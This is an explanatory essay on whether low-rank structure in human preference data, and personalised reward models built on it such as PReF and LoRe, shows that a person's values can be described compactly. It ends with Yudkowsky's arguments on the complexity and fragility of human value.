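# Low-rank structure in human preference data and whether it shows that a person's values can be modelled compactly

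## What low rank means and what it could show about values

A preference matrix is a table with one row per person and one column per option (or pair of options), where each cell holds a rating or a choice. Statisticians call the table low-rank when mixing a few patterns in different proportions for different people reproduces every row, exactly or nearly. Tables of consumer ratings are often close to low-rank, and online shops and film services rely on this for collaborative filtering, which means predicting one customer's ratings from those of similar customers. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) concludes from the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings, that factoring the table into a few patterns gives better recommendations than the older method of looking up a customer's nearest neighbours.

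Engineers who work on language models have since adopted the technique. A reward model scores a language model's answers by predicting how much people will prefer them, and some recent reward models use a few numbers to adapt the score to each user. If a few numbers capture how a person differs from everyone else, perhaps the person's values are simple. Whether this follows depends on what low rank measures, and a table small enough to check by hand shows most of what matters.

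### Four diners

Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan rate four dishes from 0 to 10.

| | Hot curry | Mild curry | Plain rice | Burnt toast | Row minus mean row | User weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | (2, −2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Ben | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Cleo | 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| Dan | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | (−2, 2, 0, 0) | −2 |
| *Mean row* | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | | |

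The mean row holds the average rating of each dish. Take it away from each person's row, and what remains is always a multiple of one pattern, (1, −1, 0, 0): some points up for hot curry and the same number down for mild. The multipliers are 2, 1, −1 and −2. One number per person therefore restores every rating exactly:

person's row = (8, 2, 5, 1) + weight × (1, −1, 0, 0)

That number is the person's user weight. The pattern is a latent dimension, a hidden axis along which people differ, which an analyst infers from the data. Here it is easy to recognise as a taste for heat. Dimensions in real data are harder to interpret. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) fits them to wine purchases and suggests that they may represent perceived prestige, or a liking for certain flavours regardless of grape or price.

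In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) make the same split in a reward model. They fit one direction shared by all users and a deviation from it for each user. The shared direction corresponds to the diners' mean row, and the deviation corresponds to "weight × pattern".

All four diners rate the toast 1, so its column is all zeros after the subtraction. The toast therefore has no effect on the latent dimension, even though it has the lowest average rating on the menu. If it contained poison and all four rated it −1,000, the mean row would become (8, 2, 5, −1,000), but the remainder would stay the same. An analyst who studied only how the diners differ would learn that they vary in their liking for spice, but not that they all want to avoid being poisoned.

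### Rank, singular values and effective rank

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of patterns whose weighted sums reproduce every row exactly. The diners' remainder has rank one, and their original table has rank two because rebuilding it takes both the mean row and the heat pattern.

Real tables almost never have low rank in this exact sense. People rate carelessly or change their minds, and one stray rating is enough to raise the count. Analysts therefore use the singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a stack of rank-one layers, the strongest first. Each layer consists of a pattern across the options, a weight for each person, and a strength, the singular value. In symbols, for a matrix M,

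M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ … ≥ 0

where vₖ is the pattern in layer k, uₖ the list of people's weights on it, and σₖ the singular value. All the u's and v's have length one, the patterns stand at right angles to each other, and so do the lists of weights. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. An analyst who keeps the first few layers and drops the rest has the closest approximation, in squared error, that so few patterns allow. For the diners' remainder there is a single layer: v₁ is (1, −1, 0, 0) divided by √2, u₁ is (2, 1, −1, −2) divided by √10, and σ₁ is √20, or about 4.47.

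A layer's explained variance is its squared singular value, σₖ², divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. In the remainder, the heat pattern explains 100% of the variance between people.

Without any subtraction, the same decomposition of the original table gives singular values of √380 (about 19.5) and 4. The first layer now accounts for 380 parts in 396, or 96%, and its pattern is proportional to (8.17, 1.83, 5, 1), very nearly the mean row. Somebody who skips the subtraction can therefore truthfully report that one dimension explains 96% of the ratings, even though that dimension consists almost entirely of what the diners agree on. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know which table it came from.

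Practitioners usually subtract offsets from the ratings. The course notes *Recommender Systems* prescribe three: a global offset, one for each item and one for each user. The global and item offsets together amount to the mean row. The user offset corrects for people who rate everything high or everything low (it is zero here because each diner's ratings add up to 16). Moving all of one person's scores up or down doesn't change that person's ranking, so *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) can centre every user's scores at zero without loss. But subtracting the mean row removes the consensus, which is lost unless the analyst stores it separately.

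Rank has the further drawback of counting a faint layer as fully as a strong one. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a graded version. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results behave like probabilities; compute their entropy, which is high when the weight spreads evenly and zero when one layer has everything; then take the exponential, to get back to a number of dimensions:

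pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

effective rank = e^H

The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the ordinary rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. Suppose the diners also disagreed about the toast and gave it 2, 0, 0 and 2. The mean row would not change, but the remainder would gain a second layer with a singular value of 2, raising its rank from one to two. The heat pattern would still explain 83% of the variance, and the effective rank would be 1.86.

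That last figure depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Psychologists tend to start from the covariance or correlation matrix, which records how strongly each pair of variables moves together. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are proportional to the squares of the singular values above, and squaring increases the large values' share of the total. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020) reviews several indices based on such eigenvalues. For the diners who disagree about toast, the entropy formula gives 1.57, a version that gives more weight to the large eigenvalues gives 1.38, and dividing the total by the largest eigenvalue gives 1.2.

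The gap can be wide in real data. Del Giudice analysed responses from 617,180 Americans to a personality questionnaire that measures 30 narrow traits, grouped by design under five broad ones. The entropy index was 17.5, and the two stricter indices were 10.8 and 4.4. Del Giudice explains that effective dimensionality summarises all the variation in a dataset, including noise, while the number of variables needed to describe the dataset's important features is a different quantity that depends on a judgement about importance. Measurement error also raises effective dimensionality by weakening correlations, and a small sample lowers it. A study in which few people rate many things may therefore find fewer dimensions than the population has.

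### From ratings to choices

People who train language models seldom collect ratings on a fixed scale. They show someone two answers and ask which is better. To get from such choices back to scores they use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, or reward, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability of choice:

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

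If two options have equal rewards, a person picks each with probability one half. If the diners' ratings are rewards in this sense, Dan, who rates hot curry 2 points above mild, picks the hot curry 88% of the time. Cleo, who rates it 4 points above mild, picks it 98% of the time, and Ben and Ann each pick it more than 99.9% of the time.

Choices depend only on the differences between a person's scores, so they reveal those scores only up to an added constant. Choices also lose much of the information in ratings. Ann loves hot curry and Cleo likes it moderately, but their choices are almost the same. Four dishes make six pairs, so four diners make 24 comparisons. Predictions from the mean row alone, with no user weights, would name the more likely choice in 22 of them. The exceptions are Ann, who would take burnt toast over mild curry, and Ben, who has no preference between them. The user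 weights in this example are real, but they add very little to the share of choices that a model predicts correctly.

The corresponding matrix has a column for each pair. It is mostly empty, since nobody judges more than a small part of all possible pairs, and this is where low rank becomes a working tool. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, describe the standard remedy: assume that the full matrix of rewards P is a product of two thin ones,

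P = WR

where R is the reward basis, a small set of scoring functions common to all users, and each row of W holds one user's weights. With few enough unknowns, scattered comparisons suffice to estimate both.

Bose and colleagues also require each user's weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. The diners' ratings fit that form too. With Ann's and Dan's rows as the basis, Ben is three quarters Ann and one quarter Dan, and Cleo is the reverse. This basis differs from "mean row plus taste for heat" but yields the same sixteen ratings. In general, if T is any invertible matrix, then WR = (WT⁻¹)(TR), so the data cannot distinguish one basis from its blends unless the analyst adds a constraint. Fitting a model with six basis functions therefore does not show that there are six human values. Eldagla and colleagues, whose method leaves the weights free, conclude that the separate columns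 of their fitted basis mean nothing by themselves. They instead report the shared direction and each user's own direction (the shared one plus that user's deviation), which do not change with the basis.

### Why a few questions can be enough

An assistant has to order for a fifth diner, Eve. Starting from nothing, it would have to ask her about every dish on the menu. If it already has the mean row and the heat pattern, it needs only one rating. Eve gives hot curry 8.5, so her weight is 0.5, which gives ratings of 1.5, 5 and 1 for the other dishes.

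Choices carry less information than ratings, so the assistant would need to ask several questions and choose them carefully. Asking someone to choose between rice and toast would reveal nothing about their weight, because the gap is 4 for everybody. Mild curry against toast is more useful because the gap is 1 minus the weight, so the answer separates people with weights above 1 from people with weights below it. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that selects each comparison according to how uncertain the user's answer still is. The paper reports that 10 to 20 questions determine a new user's weights, whereas a separate reward model for each person would typically take thousands of examples. This saving depends on preferences being low-dimensional, which the paper acknowledges is an assumption.

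The assumption can fail for a particular person. Suppose Eve has a severe allergy to rice. No value of her weight can represent this. The assistant will confidently predict a 5 for rice, as it does for everyone, because the four people it learned from had no such allergy. If it chooses questions for what they reveal about her weight, it will never ask about rice.

### Three claims that low rank might support

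With the example in hand, it is possible to separate three claims that are easy to run together.

One claim is that *people differ along few dimensions*. It concerns what remains after the subtraction, and it holds exactly for the diners. But the number of dimensions depends on which people and dishes are in the table. Adding a diner with an allergy, or a column for a dish that some refuse on religious grounds, may increase it.

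Another claim is that *a person is compact given a shared model*, meaning that a few numbers can describe what the person values to a system that already has what people hold in common. Dan's number, −2, is a complete description for anyone who has the mean row and the heat pattern, but nobody else can interpret it. This claim requires that people differ along few dimensions and that somebody has learned the shared part correctly for all the options that will come up.

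The most ambitious claim is that *values are compact in themselves*, meaning that their whole description is short, including the part people share. The diners' remainder can't show whether this is true. If the menu had a million dishes and the average ratings followed no rule shorter than the list itself, the remainder could still have rank one, with a single number for each diner, but describing what any of them wants would take a million entries. Similarly, if four diners were identical, their remainder would be zero everywhere and no numbers would be needed to tell them apart, whether they valued one thing or ten thousand.

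Preferences that are simple to describe can also produce a table of high rank. If a group of people rate a menu of 366 dishes, one for each day of the year, and each person gives 10 to the dish for their own birthday and 0 to the rest, then one date describes each person, yet the rank of the table equals the number of different birthdays in the group. Low rank captures only simplicity that takes the form of weighted sums. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* drops that restriction by giving each item a few hidden features and letting each user respond to them through a function of any shape. In that model, people can respond to only a few features and still produce a table of high rank.

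So low rank in the differences between people directly supports the claim that they differ along few dimensions. It also supports the claim that a person's values are compact given a shared model, but only if that model is good. It has no bearing on whether values are compact in themselves.

Even the modest claim needs evidence from outside the fitted model, because an analyst who allows five patterns will get at most five back. Simulated data can be low-rank by design. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) draws one population of artificial users from a distribution concentrated along a few directions, with a little scatter outside them, and adds a control population without that structure. Low rank can also result from a data-processing error. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe formatted preferred answers as plain text and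 rejected ones as lists with brackets and quotation marks. Every pattern in the learned basis converged on the single direction that separated the two formats, and the convergence disappeared once they corrected the error.

People interpret the low-rank pattern in four ways. Many builders of personalised reward models think a few numbers are enough to describe a person, once a system has learned what people have in common. Those who regard human values as complex reply that the complexity lies in what people share, and that subtracting the shared part hides it. Sceptics attribute low rank to who took part, what they rated and how many patterns the analyst allowed. Some accept the pattern for curries, films and prose style but expect it to fail for high-stakes choices, meaning those about life, health, rights, large sums of money or irreversible outcomes.

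## The case that a few numbers describe a person's preferences

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward function, which describes an average person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the drawback using a subjective question to which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell people apart can either always give the more popular answer, which disappoints the same 49% every time, or vary its answers in proportion to their popularity, which disappoints everyone about half the time.

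They also give a formula for the gain from telling people apart. Let q be the probability that a given person prefers the first of two answers, and let E denote the average over people. Giving everyone the same answer, whichever is more popular, matches a person's preference with probability max(E[q], 1 − E[q]). Choosing the likelier answer for each person succeeds with probability E[max(q, 1 − q)], which is never smaller. If everyone in the example has a firm preference, these probabilities are 51% and 100%.

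Training a separate reward model for each person would capture these differences, but each person would have to answer more questions than most people will. Sorting people by nationality, age or personality requires fewer answers, though Bose and colleagues object that members of the same category can differ greatly. The low-rank proposal is that people judge answers by the same criteria but weigh them differently. A system can then learn the criteria from everybody's choices and each person's weights from their own choices. Nobody has to put their criteria into words, which many people would find hard.

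### The common model

The reward of user u for answer y to prompt x is a weighted sum of K basis functions:

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + w_u2 φ₂(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y)

The φ's are the reward basis, and only the K weights are personal. With this reward, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

probability that u prefers y to y′ = σ(w_u · [φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The four diners fit this form with K = 2 if we count the mean row as a basis function with a weight of 1 for everyone.

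The diners chose from a menu of four dishes, whereas a language model can produce practically any text. Bose and colleagues note that the number of possible texts is the vocabulary size (at least 32,000 words and word fragments in current models) raised to the power of the text's length, so no table could have a column for each. The basis therefore has to consist of functions that a neural network computes from the text. These functions can also score answers that nobody has rated. In the simplest version of their method, they freeze an existing reward model and replace its last step with a small matrix that produces K scores instead of one.

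Nearly all the complexity is in this shared network. Barreto and colleagues use a language model with about 2 billion parameters, all shared by every user, and in one of their main set-ups each user adds just 32 weights. They recommend keeping the personal part small because a new user can then supply it quickly. In its strongest form, then, the case requires only that the differences between people be simple enough to describe with a few numbers, given a shared model. Judging an answer can still be complicated. A basis function may be as intricate as the network allows, and may respond to accuracy, tone or tact in ways that no one could write down.

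### Learning the basis

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF, for "Personalization via Reward Factorization". It starts from a preference matrix A with a column for each pair of answers. A cell contains 1 if the user preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. Behind these choices the method supposes a table of probabilities,

P = σ(WΦ)

where W holds the users' weights and Φ holds, for each pair, the difference between the two answers' basis scores. It is the product WΦ that has rank K at most. The probabilities and the observed choices need not be low-rank themselves, because σ bends the numbers.

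The natural way to fit the model is to look for the weights and basis functions that make the observed choices most probable. But the weights multiply the basis scores and both are unknown, so the search has many local optima, and the result depends heavily on where it starts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained from random starting points varied a good deal. Their procedure has three steps:

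1. Compute the singular value decomposition of A and keep the K strongest layers. The users' weights start at √σₖ · uₖ and the pairs' scores at √σₖ · vₖ, so that each side gets an equal share of the layer's strength σₖ.
2. Train the network to reproduce those starting scores from the texts of the answers. This replaces a list of numbers for known pairs with a function that applies to any text.
3. Adjust the network and the weights together to make the observed choices more probable, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

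The penalty is needed because doubling every weight and halving every basis score leaves the predictions unchanged, and without a penalty either the weights or the scores tended to become very large in practice. The penalty does not single out a particular set of criteria, because rotating the basis and the weights together changes neither the predictions nor the penalty.

The decomposition in step 1 also requires many people to have judged the same pairs of answers. Most public datasets lack this overlap, and Shenfeld and colleagues filled the gap largely with users simulated by language models.

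### Fitting a new user

Once the basis is in place, fitting a newcomer is much easier than learning the basis was. The network stays frozen and turns each comparison s into a list of K known numbers, dₛ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). The newcomer's choice aₛ is 1 for the first answer and 0 for the second. The best weights are those that maximise

L(w) = Σ [aₛ ln σ(w · dₛ) + (1 − aₛ) ln(1 − σ(w · dₛ))] − (β/2)‖w‖²

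where β sets the strength of the penalty. (The published formula has a plus sign before the penalty, but the argument that follows needs a minus.) This is ordinary logistic regression, one of the oldest tools in statistics, with K unknowns.

The function L is concave, meaning that it curves downwards in every direction. Along any direction v of length one, its second derivative is

−Σ σ′(w · dₛ)(dₛ · v)² − β

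where σ′ = σ(1 − σ) is the slope of σ. Every term is negative or zero, and −β is strictly negative. L therefore has a single peak, and a standard routine will find it from any starting point. The difficulty in learning the basis came from two unknowns multiplying each other, and here one of them is already known.

Having only K unknowns also reduces the number of questions a newcomer has to answer. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse a model of the same form. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training language models on people's choices.) They prove an upper bound on how far a system tuned to a newcomer's estimated reward falls short of one tuned to the true reward. The bound has two main terms. The error from learning the basis shrinks as the total number of comparisons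 from all users grows, while the error from learning the newcomer's weights shrinks only with the newcomer's own n answers, roughly as √(K/n). They also prove that no method can improve on the order of √(K/n) in the worst case, so the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows about in proportion to K.

This explains why a small K means few questions, but it does not give a specific number, because the theorems leave their constants unspecified. Shenfeld and colleagues got their figure of 10 to 20 from their experiments.

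### Choosing the next question

To measure how uncertain a user's next answer still is, Shenfeld and colleagues take the set of all weights that remain plausible given the earlier answers, and score a possible comparison by how much its predicted outcome varies across the set. Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so they approximate the set by an ellipsoid around the current estimate w. The uncertainty of a comparison with difference d is then proportional to

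√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ σ′(w · dₛ) dₛdₛᵀ + βI

and I is the identity matrix. H adds up what the earlier questions revealed in each direction. A question contributes most when either answer was equally likely, since σ′ then has its highest value, ¼. It contributes almost nothing when the outcome was a foregone conclusion.

Suppose there are two basis functions, length and formality, and β is 1. A new user has compared four pairs of answers. The answers in each pair differed by one unit in length and were equally formal. The user picked the longer answer twice and the shorter one twice, so the best estimate of both weights is still zero. H is then 4 × ¼ + 1 = 2 in the direction of length and 1 in the direction of formality. Another question about length has an uncertainty of √(1/2), or about 0.71, while one about formality has an uncertainty of 1, so the next question should be about formality.

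PReF finds the direction in which H is smallest and has a language model write two answers that lie at opposite ends of it, so it does not have to find such a pair among existing answers. In the paper's tests, 15 questions chosen by uncertainty worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

If two answers differ only in something that no basis function measures, as with Eve's allergy to rice, d and the uncertainty are both zero, however much the difference matters to the person.

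### What the variants can represent

Barreto and colleagues call their version a reward-feature model. They say it has the same architecture as PReF and LoRe, which other groups developed at the same time. The versions differ in which weights they allow, which affects whose preferences they can describe.

In PReF and the reward-feature model, a weight can be any number, so a single basis function for length can serve people who like long answers (a positive weight), people who like short ones (a negative weight) and people who don't care (zero). In LoRe, the weights are non-negative and add up to one, so a single basis function would give everybody a weight of 1 and therefore the same reward. To express opposite tastes, LoRe needs a function for each extreme, with every user somewhere between them. K basis functions therefore leave only K − 1 free numbers per person in LoRe, so six basis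 functions give five free numbers there and six in the other two models.

LoRe also cannot represent anyone as more extreme than its basis. If the basis consists of Ann's and Dan's rows, a newcomer who likes heat even more than Ann does will be modelled as identical to Ann. But the constraint offers some protection when data are scarce. Without any constraint or penalty, someone who picked the longer answer in all three of their comparisons might get an enormous weight on length, which LoRe rules out.

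Park and colleagues also propose sorting users into groups and training a model for each group, a coarser option that represents each person by a single label.

Ideal-point models instead place each person at a point in a space of answers, and the closer an answer lies to that point, the better the person likes it. Chen and colleagues introduced one such model, PAL, in 2024. As Bose and colleagues describe it, one version of PAL builds each person's ideal point from a mixture of shared prototypes and scores an answer by its squared distance from that point. This captures the common case where someone wants neither too little of a thing nor too much. Suppose three answers are 100, 300 and 900 words long, and a reader's ideal length is 300. With length measured in hundreds of words, their rewards are minus the squared distances, or −4, 0 and −36. No single weight on length could rank the middle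 answer first.

Yet a weighted sum can do the same if its basis includes the square of the length. For an answer of length x and an ideal length z,

−(x − z)² = −x² + 2zx − z²

The last term is the same for every answer, so it never affects a choice. The first term has a weight of −1 for everybody, so 2z is the only weight that differs between people. The squared-distance version of PAL is therefore also a low-rank model, with one more basis function than its space has dimensions. Bose and colleagues note that another version of PAL, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, is a special case of their formula.

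Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, departs further from the common model. An encoder network turns a user's past comparisons into a short code, and a second network uses that code to assign a reward to an answer. The reward need not be a weighted sum, so VPL's users can have short descriptions and still produce a table of high rank, like the diners who each love the dish for their own birthday. A few numbers can therefore describe a person's preferences without the table having low rank, although low rank is the most convenient case. The drawback of this more flexible model is that fitting a user is no longer guaranteed to have a single solution.

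Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, return to weighted sums but object that a bare list of weights gives no sign of how reliable it is. In their method, a network turns each of a user's comparisons into a bell curve in a shared space, with a centre μᵢ and a spread σᵢ. It then combines the curves, giving more say to the narrow ones:

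μ_u = Σ(μᵢ/σᵢ²) / Σ(1/σᵢ²) and 1/σ_u² = Σ(1/σᵢ²)

Each basis function has a bell curve in the same space as the user's, and the user's weight on that function increases as the two curves match more closely in centre and spread. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and add up to one. (Lee and colleagues describe PReF as having the same constraint, but the PReF paper does not constrain the weights.) A new user's weights need no fitting, because the network produces them directly.

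The method also makes predictions more cautious when the basis functions disagree. Suppose a user has a weight of one half on each of two functions, and the first answer scores 3 points higher than the second on one function and 1 point lower on the other. The weighted difference is 1, for which the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 73% chance of choosing the first answer. Lee and colleagues divide the difference by a factor that grows with the disagreement, which lowers the prediction to 65%. This makes sense if the even split reflects a lack of evidence, but less sense if the user has a settled liking for an even blend, and the formula gives the same prediction in both cases.

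The combined spread σ_u has a related weakness. It shrinks with each new comparison, even one that contradicts the others, because the network sets each σᵢ from a single comparison. Contradictory answers show up only indirectly, as weights spread over several basis functions.

### Why more answers cannot replace more people

All these methods describe a newcomer in terms learned from other people, so it matters how many others there were. Barreto and colleagues analyse a dataset in which m raters, drawn at random from a population, each judge n pairs. They take any fixed reward model and compare its average loss on this dataset with its average loss over the whole population. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts choices, here on a scale from 0 to 1.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two is no larger than

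(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is the variance of each person's loss across comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is the variance of people's average losses, which is large when the model fits some people much better than others.

The number of answers per rater, n, divides only V_within. However large n becomes, V_between stays. The number of raters, m, reduces everything, and the bound falls towards zero roughly as 1/√m. To see what this means in practice, take V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05:

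| Raters | Answers from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

With 100 raters, increasing the number of answers from ten each to infinitely many barely lowers the bound. If the original 1,000 answers instead came from 1,000 people, one each, the bound would fall by more than half.

Barreto and colleagues interpret the remainder in the upper bound as error that more answers from the same raters cannot remove. The bound alone does not prove this, since it can level off while the error keeps falling, but a direct argument supports them. Unlimited answers would show exactly how well the model suits each of the 100 raters. But those raters are still a sample, and their average will typically differ from the population's by about √(V_between/m), which is 0.01 in this example.

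A second theorem extends the result from a fixed model to one trained on the data. It adds a penalty for flexibility, which grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. A personalised model incurs this penalty without any benefit if everyone agrees, but if people disagree, it can reach a lower loss than any impersonal model, which may outweigh the penalty.

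For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is smallest when every answer comes from a different person. But nobody can estimate several weights from one answer. To apply their theorem to new people, Barreto and colleagues treat fitting the weights as part of running the model, which requires an additional batch of answers from each person. The practical advice is to recruit many raters and ask each a modest number of questions.

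The theorem holds for any class of reward models, low-rank or not. It shows how many people are needed to learn the shared part well, but it gives no reason to expect K to be small.

### What the methods assume

None of the theorems or algorithms above establishes that people differ along few dimensions. Park and colleagues are the most explicit about this. They state as their first assumption, which they call realizability, that each person's true reward for a text τ has the form

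r_u*(τ) = θ_u* · ψ*(φ(τ))

Here φ is an existing network that turns a text into d numbers, ψ* reduces these to k numbers, where k is much smaller than d, and θ_u* is a list of k personal weights of limited size. The realizability assumption also requires ψ* to belong to the family of functions that the algorithm searches. The guarantees do not cover anyone whose reward does not meet these conditions.

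The assumption greatly reduces the data needed because there are fewer parameters to fit. Suppose there are 1,000 users, d is 4,096, k is 6 and ψ* is linear. Fitting every user separately requires 1,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 4.1 million. Fitting a shared ψ* requires 4,096 × 6 for the basis and 1,000 × 6 for the users, or about 31,000.

Park and colleagues also assume that users' weights are diverse, spreading over all k directions. The smallest of the k squared singular values of the table of weights must be at least of the order of N/k, where N is the number of users. With 1,000 users and six directions, that is about 167. If one user has a weight of 1 on some direction, say the avoidance of rice, and everyone else has zero, the squared singular value for that direction is about 1, far too small to meet the condition. The theory's guarantee therefore covers criteria on which many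 people differ, which excludes a concern that is vital to very few.

The other papers adopt low dimension less formally. Shenfeld and colleagues cite a study of musical taste in support, and Bose and colleagues take the assumption from earlier work on ranking. Barreto and colleagues first state as fact that a linear combination of general features can capture individual preferences, but they call this an assumption when they define their model. Their main experiments use simulated raters, each of whom likes or dislikes 13 features that the authors chose.

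Barreto and colleagues' "fact" is true of any group if the number of features is unlimited. A thousand people with nothing in common still fit a model with a thousand basis functions, one for each person's reward. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features may turn into a set of separate models. Their "fact" is informative only if a few functions are enough, including for people who were not in the data.

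None of these papers concludes that human values are simple in themselves. They aim to adapt a system to its users efficiently, and for that purpose the shared network can be simple or enormously complicated. Others may have concluded that values are simple, but this does not follow from a commitment to personalisation alone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for personalisation as strongly as anyone and describes preferences as having many dimensions. The same person may want directness in one situation and caution in another, depending on the task, their expertise, or how urgent the matter is. The paper concludes that no static model of preferences can capture such variation.

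A low-rank model can partly account for people wanting different things in different situations, because its basis functions take both the prompt and the answer as input. They can reward bluntness when the prompt asks for a code fix and gentleness when it asks about a diagnosis. A person's weights can therefore stay fixed while their preferences vary, provided that the prompt reveals the situation. The model stops being compact if preferences vary across situations in many unrelated ways. For example, if someone's liking for bluntness on one topic didn't help predict their liking for it on any other, a hundred topics would require a hundred weights.

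## The case that the complexity lies in what people share

People who think human values are complex can accept that a few weights are enough to tell one person from another. They deny that this makes values simple, because the weights only work with a shared model, which may be enormous. Part of their argument is mathematical and holds for any values. The rest depends on what people actually care about, and is more open to doubt.

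### Why rank sets no limit on the shared part

Write person u's reward for an option x as

r_u(x) = s(x) + d_u(x)

where s(x) is the average reward over everyone and d_u(x) is the per-user deviation. What held for the poisoned toast holds for every option: replacing s with another function leaves the deviations, and so their rank, unchanged. A given rank is therefore compatible with every possible shared part.

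Theorists measure how complicated s is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. Suppose a menu has a million dishes and the shared score of each is a whole number from 0 to 10. There are 11^1,000,000 possible lists of scores, so it takes about 3.46 million bits to single one out. Fewer than one list in 500 has a program more than ten bits shorter than that, because there are far fewer short programs than lists. Almost every possible shared part therefore needs a program about as long as the full list of scores, even if one number per person covers all the disagreement.

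Real values are not drawn at random from the possible lists. If the average rating simply rose with a dish's sugar content, s could be described in one line. The counting argument shows only that we cannot tell from low rank whether s has such a short description.

The same notation makes the difference between the two kinds of compactness exact. Write C(a) for the complexity of a, and C(a | b) for the complexity of a to someone who already has b. Then

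C(r_u) ≤ C(shared model) + C(w_u | shared model) + a small constant

where w_u stands for the user's weights. A person's values are compact given a shared model if the second term on the right is small. They are compact in themselves if the left side is small, and a small second term does not guarantee that. A thirteen-digit ISBN identifies *War and Peace* to anyone with a library, but the novel is a good deal longer than thirteen digits.

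### Where the numbers are

Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, represents a text as an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A personalised reward model with eight basis functions on top of it would divide up as follows, at two bytes per number:

| Part | Numbers | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One user's weights | 8 | 16 bytes |
| Reward basis (8 × 4,096) | 32,768 | 66 kilobytes |
| Network that produces the embeddings | about 8 billion | 16 gigabytes |

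A million users would add 8 million weights, a thousandth of the network.

Eight billion is still a poor estimate of how complex values are. The network also stores grammar, geography and a lot of programming, and a smaller network might judge answers just as well. But it is hard to say which parameters one could remove. To judge an answer about medication, a system needs to know what the drug does as well as what counts as harm, and people who say they want their mother to be safe rely on a lot of knowledge about what could happen to her. The table shows where most of a personalised reward model's parameters are, but not how many of those concern values.

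### Yudkowsky on complexity and fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that the values people share take a lot of information to describe. His *Complexity of value* (2016) defines the idea by imagining an AI that, once its programmers finish it, will never look at a human being again. For the AI to do the right things, its goals would have to contain a large amount of data, and no short goal would be acceptable. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, and Yudkowsky doubts that a page of Python code could encode the list.

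The definition is compatible with learning values. In a 2011 paper, Yudkowsky himself recommended detailed learning from human values. Today's reward models are trained to do roughly this, though on far narrower material than he had in mind.

Fragility is the separate claim that leaving out a single component of human value can ruin the result. The wiki entry on the complexity of value at LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, compares it to a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to someone 90% like your friend. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives three examples. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience until the end of time. A mind that valued our feelings but not what they are about might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing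 either. A mind that gave no value to experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky is unsure whether this is possible.

Nearly everyone dislikes endless repetition, so no latent dimension will represent it, just as none represents the dislike of burnt toast. The dislike of repetition is also harder to learn, because the diners rated the toast, but no preference dataset asks people to compare an eternity of one experience with an ordinary future.

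How much value is lost when a component is left out depends on how the components combine. Losing one of ten equal components removes a tenth of the value if value is their sum, and all of it if value is their product. Yudkowsky claims that several components of human value behave like factors in a product, though he allows that many do not. In the essay, he argues for this mostly by example and says that a full defence would draw on three quarters of his earlier posts.

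*On the fragility of values*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that values are fragile while somebody is defining them but argues that they are robust afterwards. Let U be a complete statement of human values and W any other goal whose scores lie between 0 and 1. An AI that maximises U + W scores at most one point lower on U than an AI that maximises U alone, because W can offset a loss of at most one point. If one point is a small amount on U's scale, the outcome is good. Adding a foreign goal can therefore be harmless, even though leaving out a human one is fatal. One reader objected that an omitted goal may be met anyway, just as the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it.

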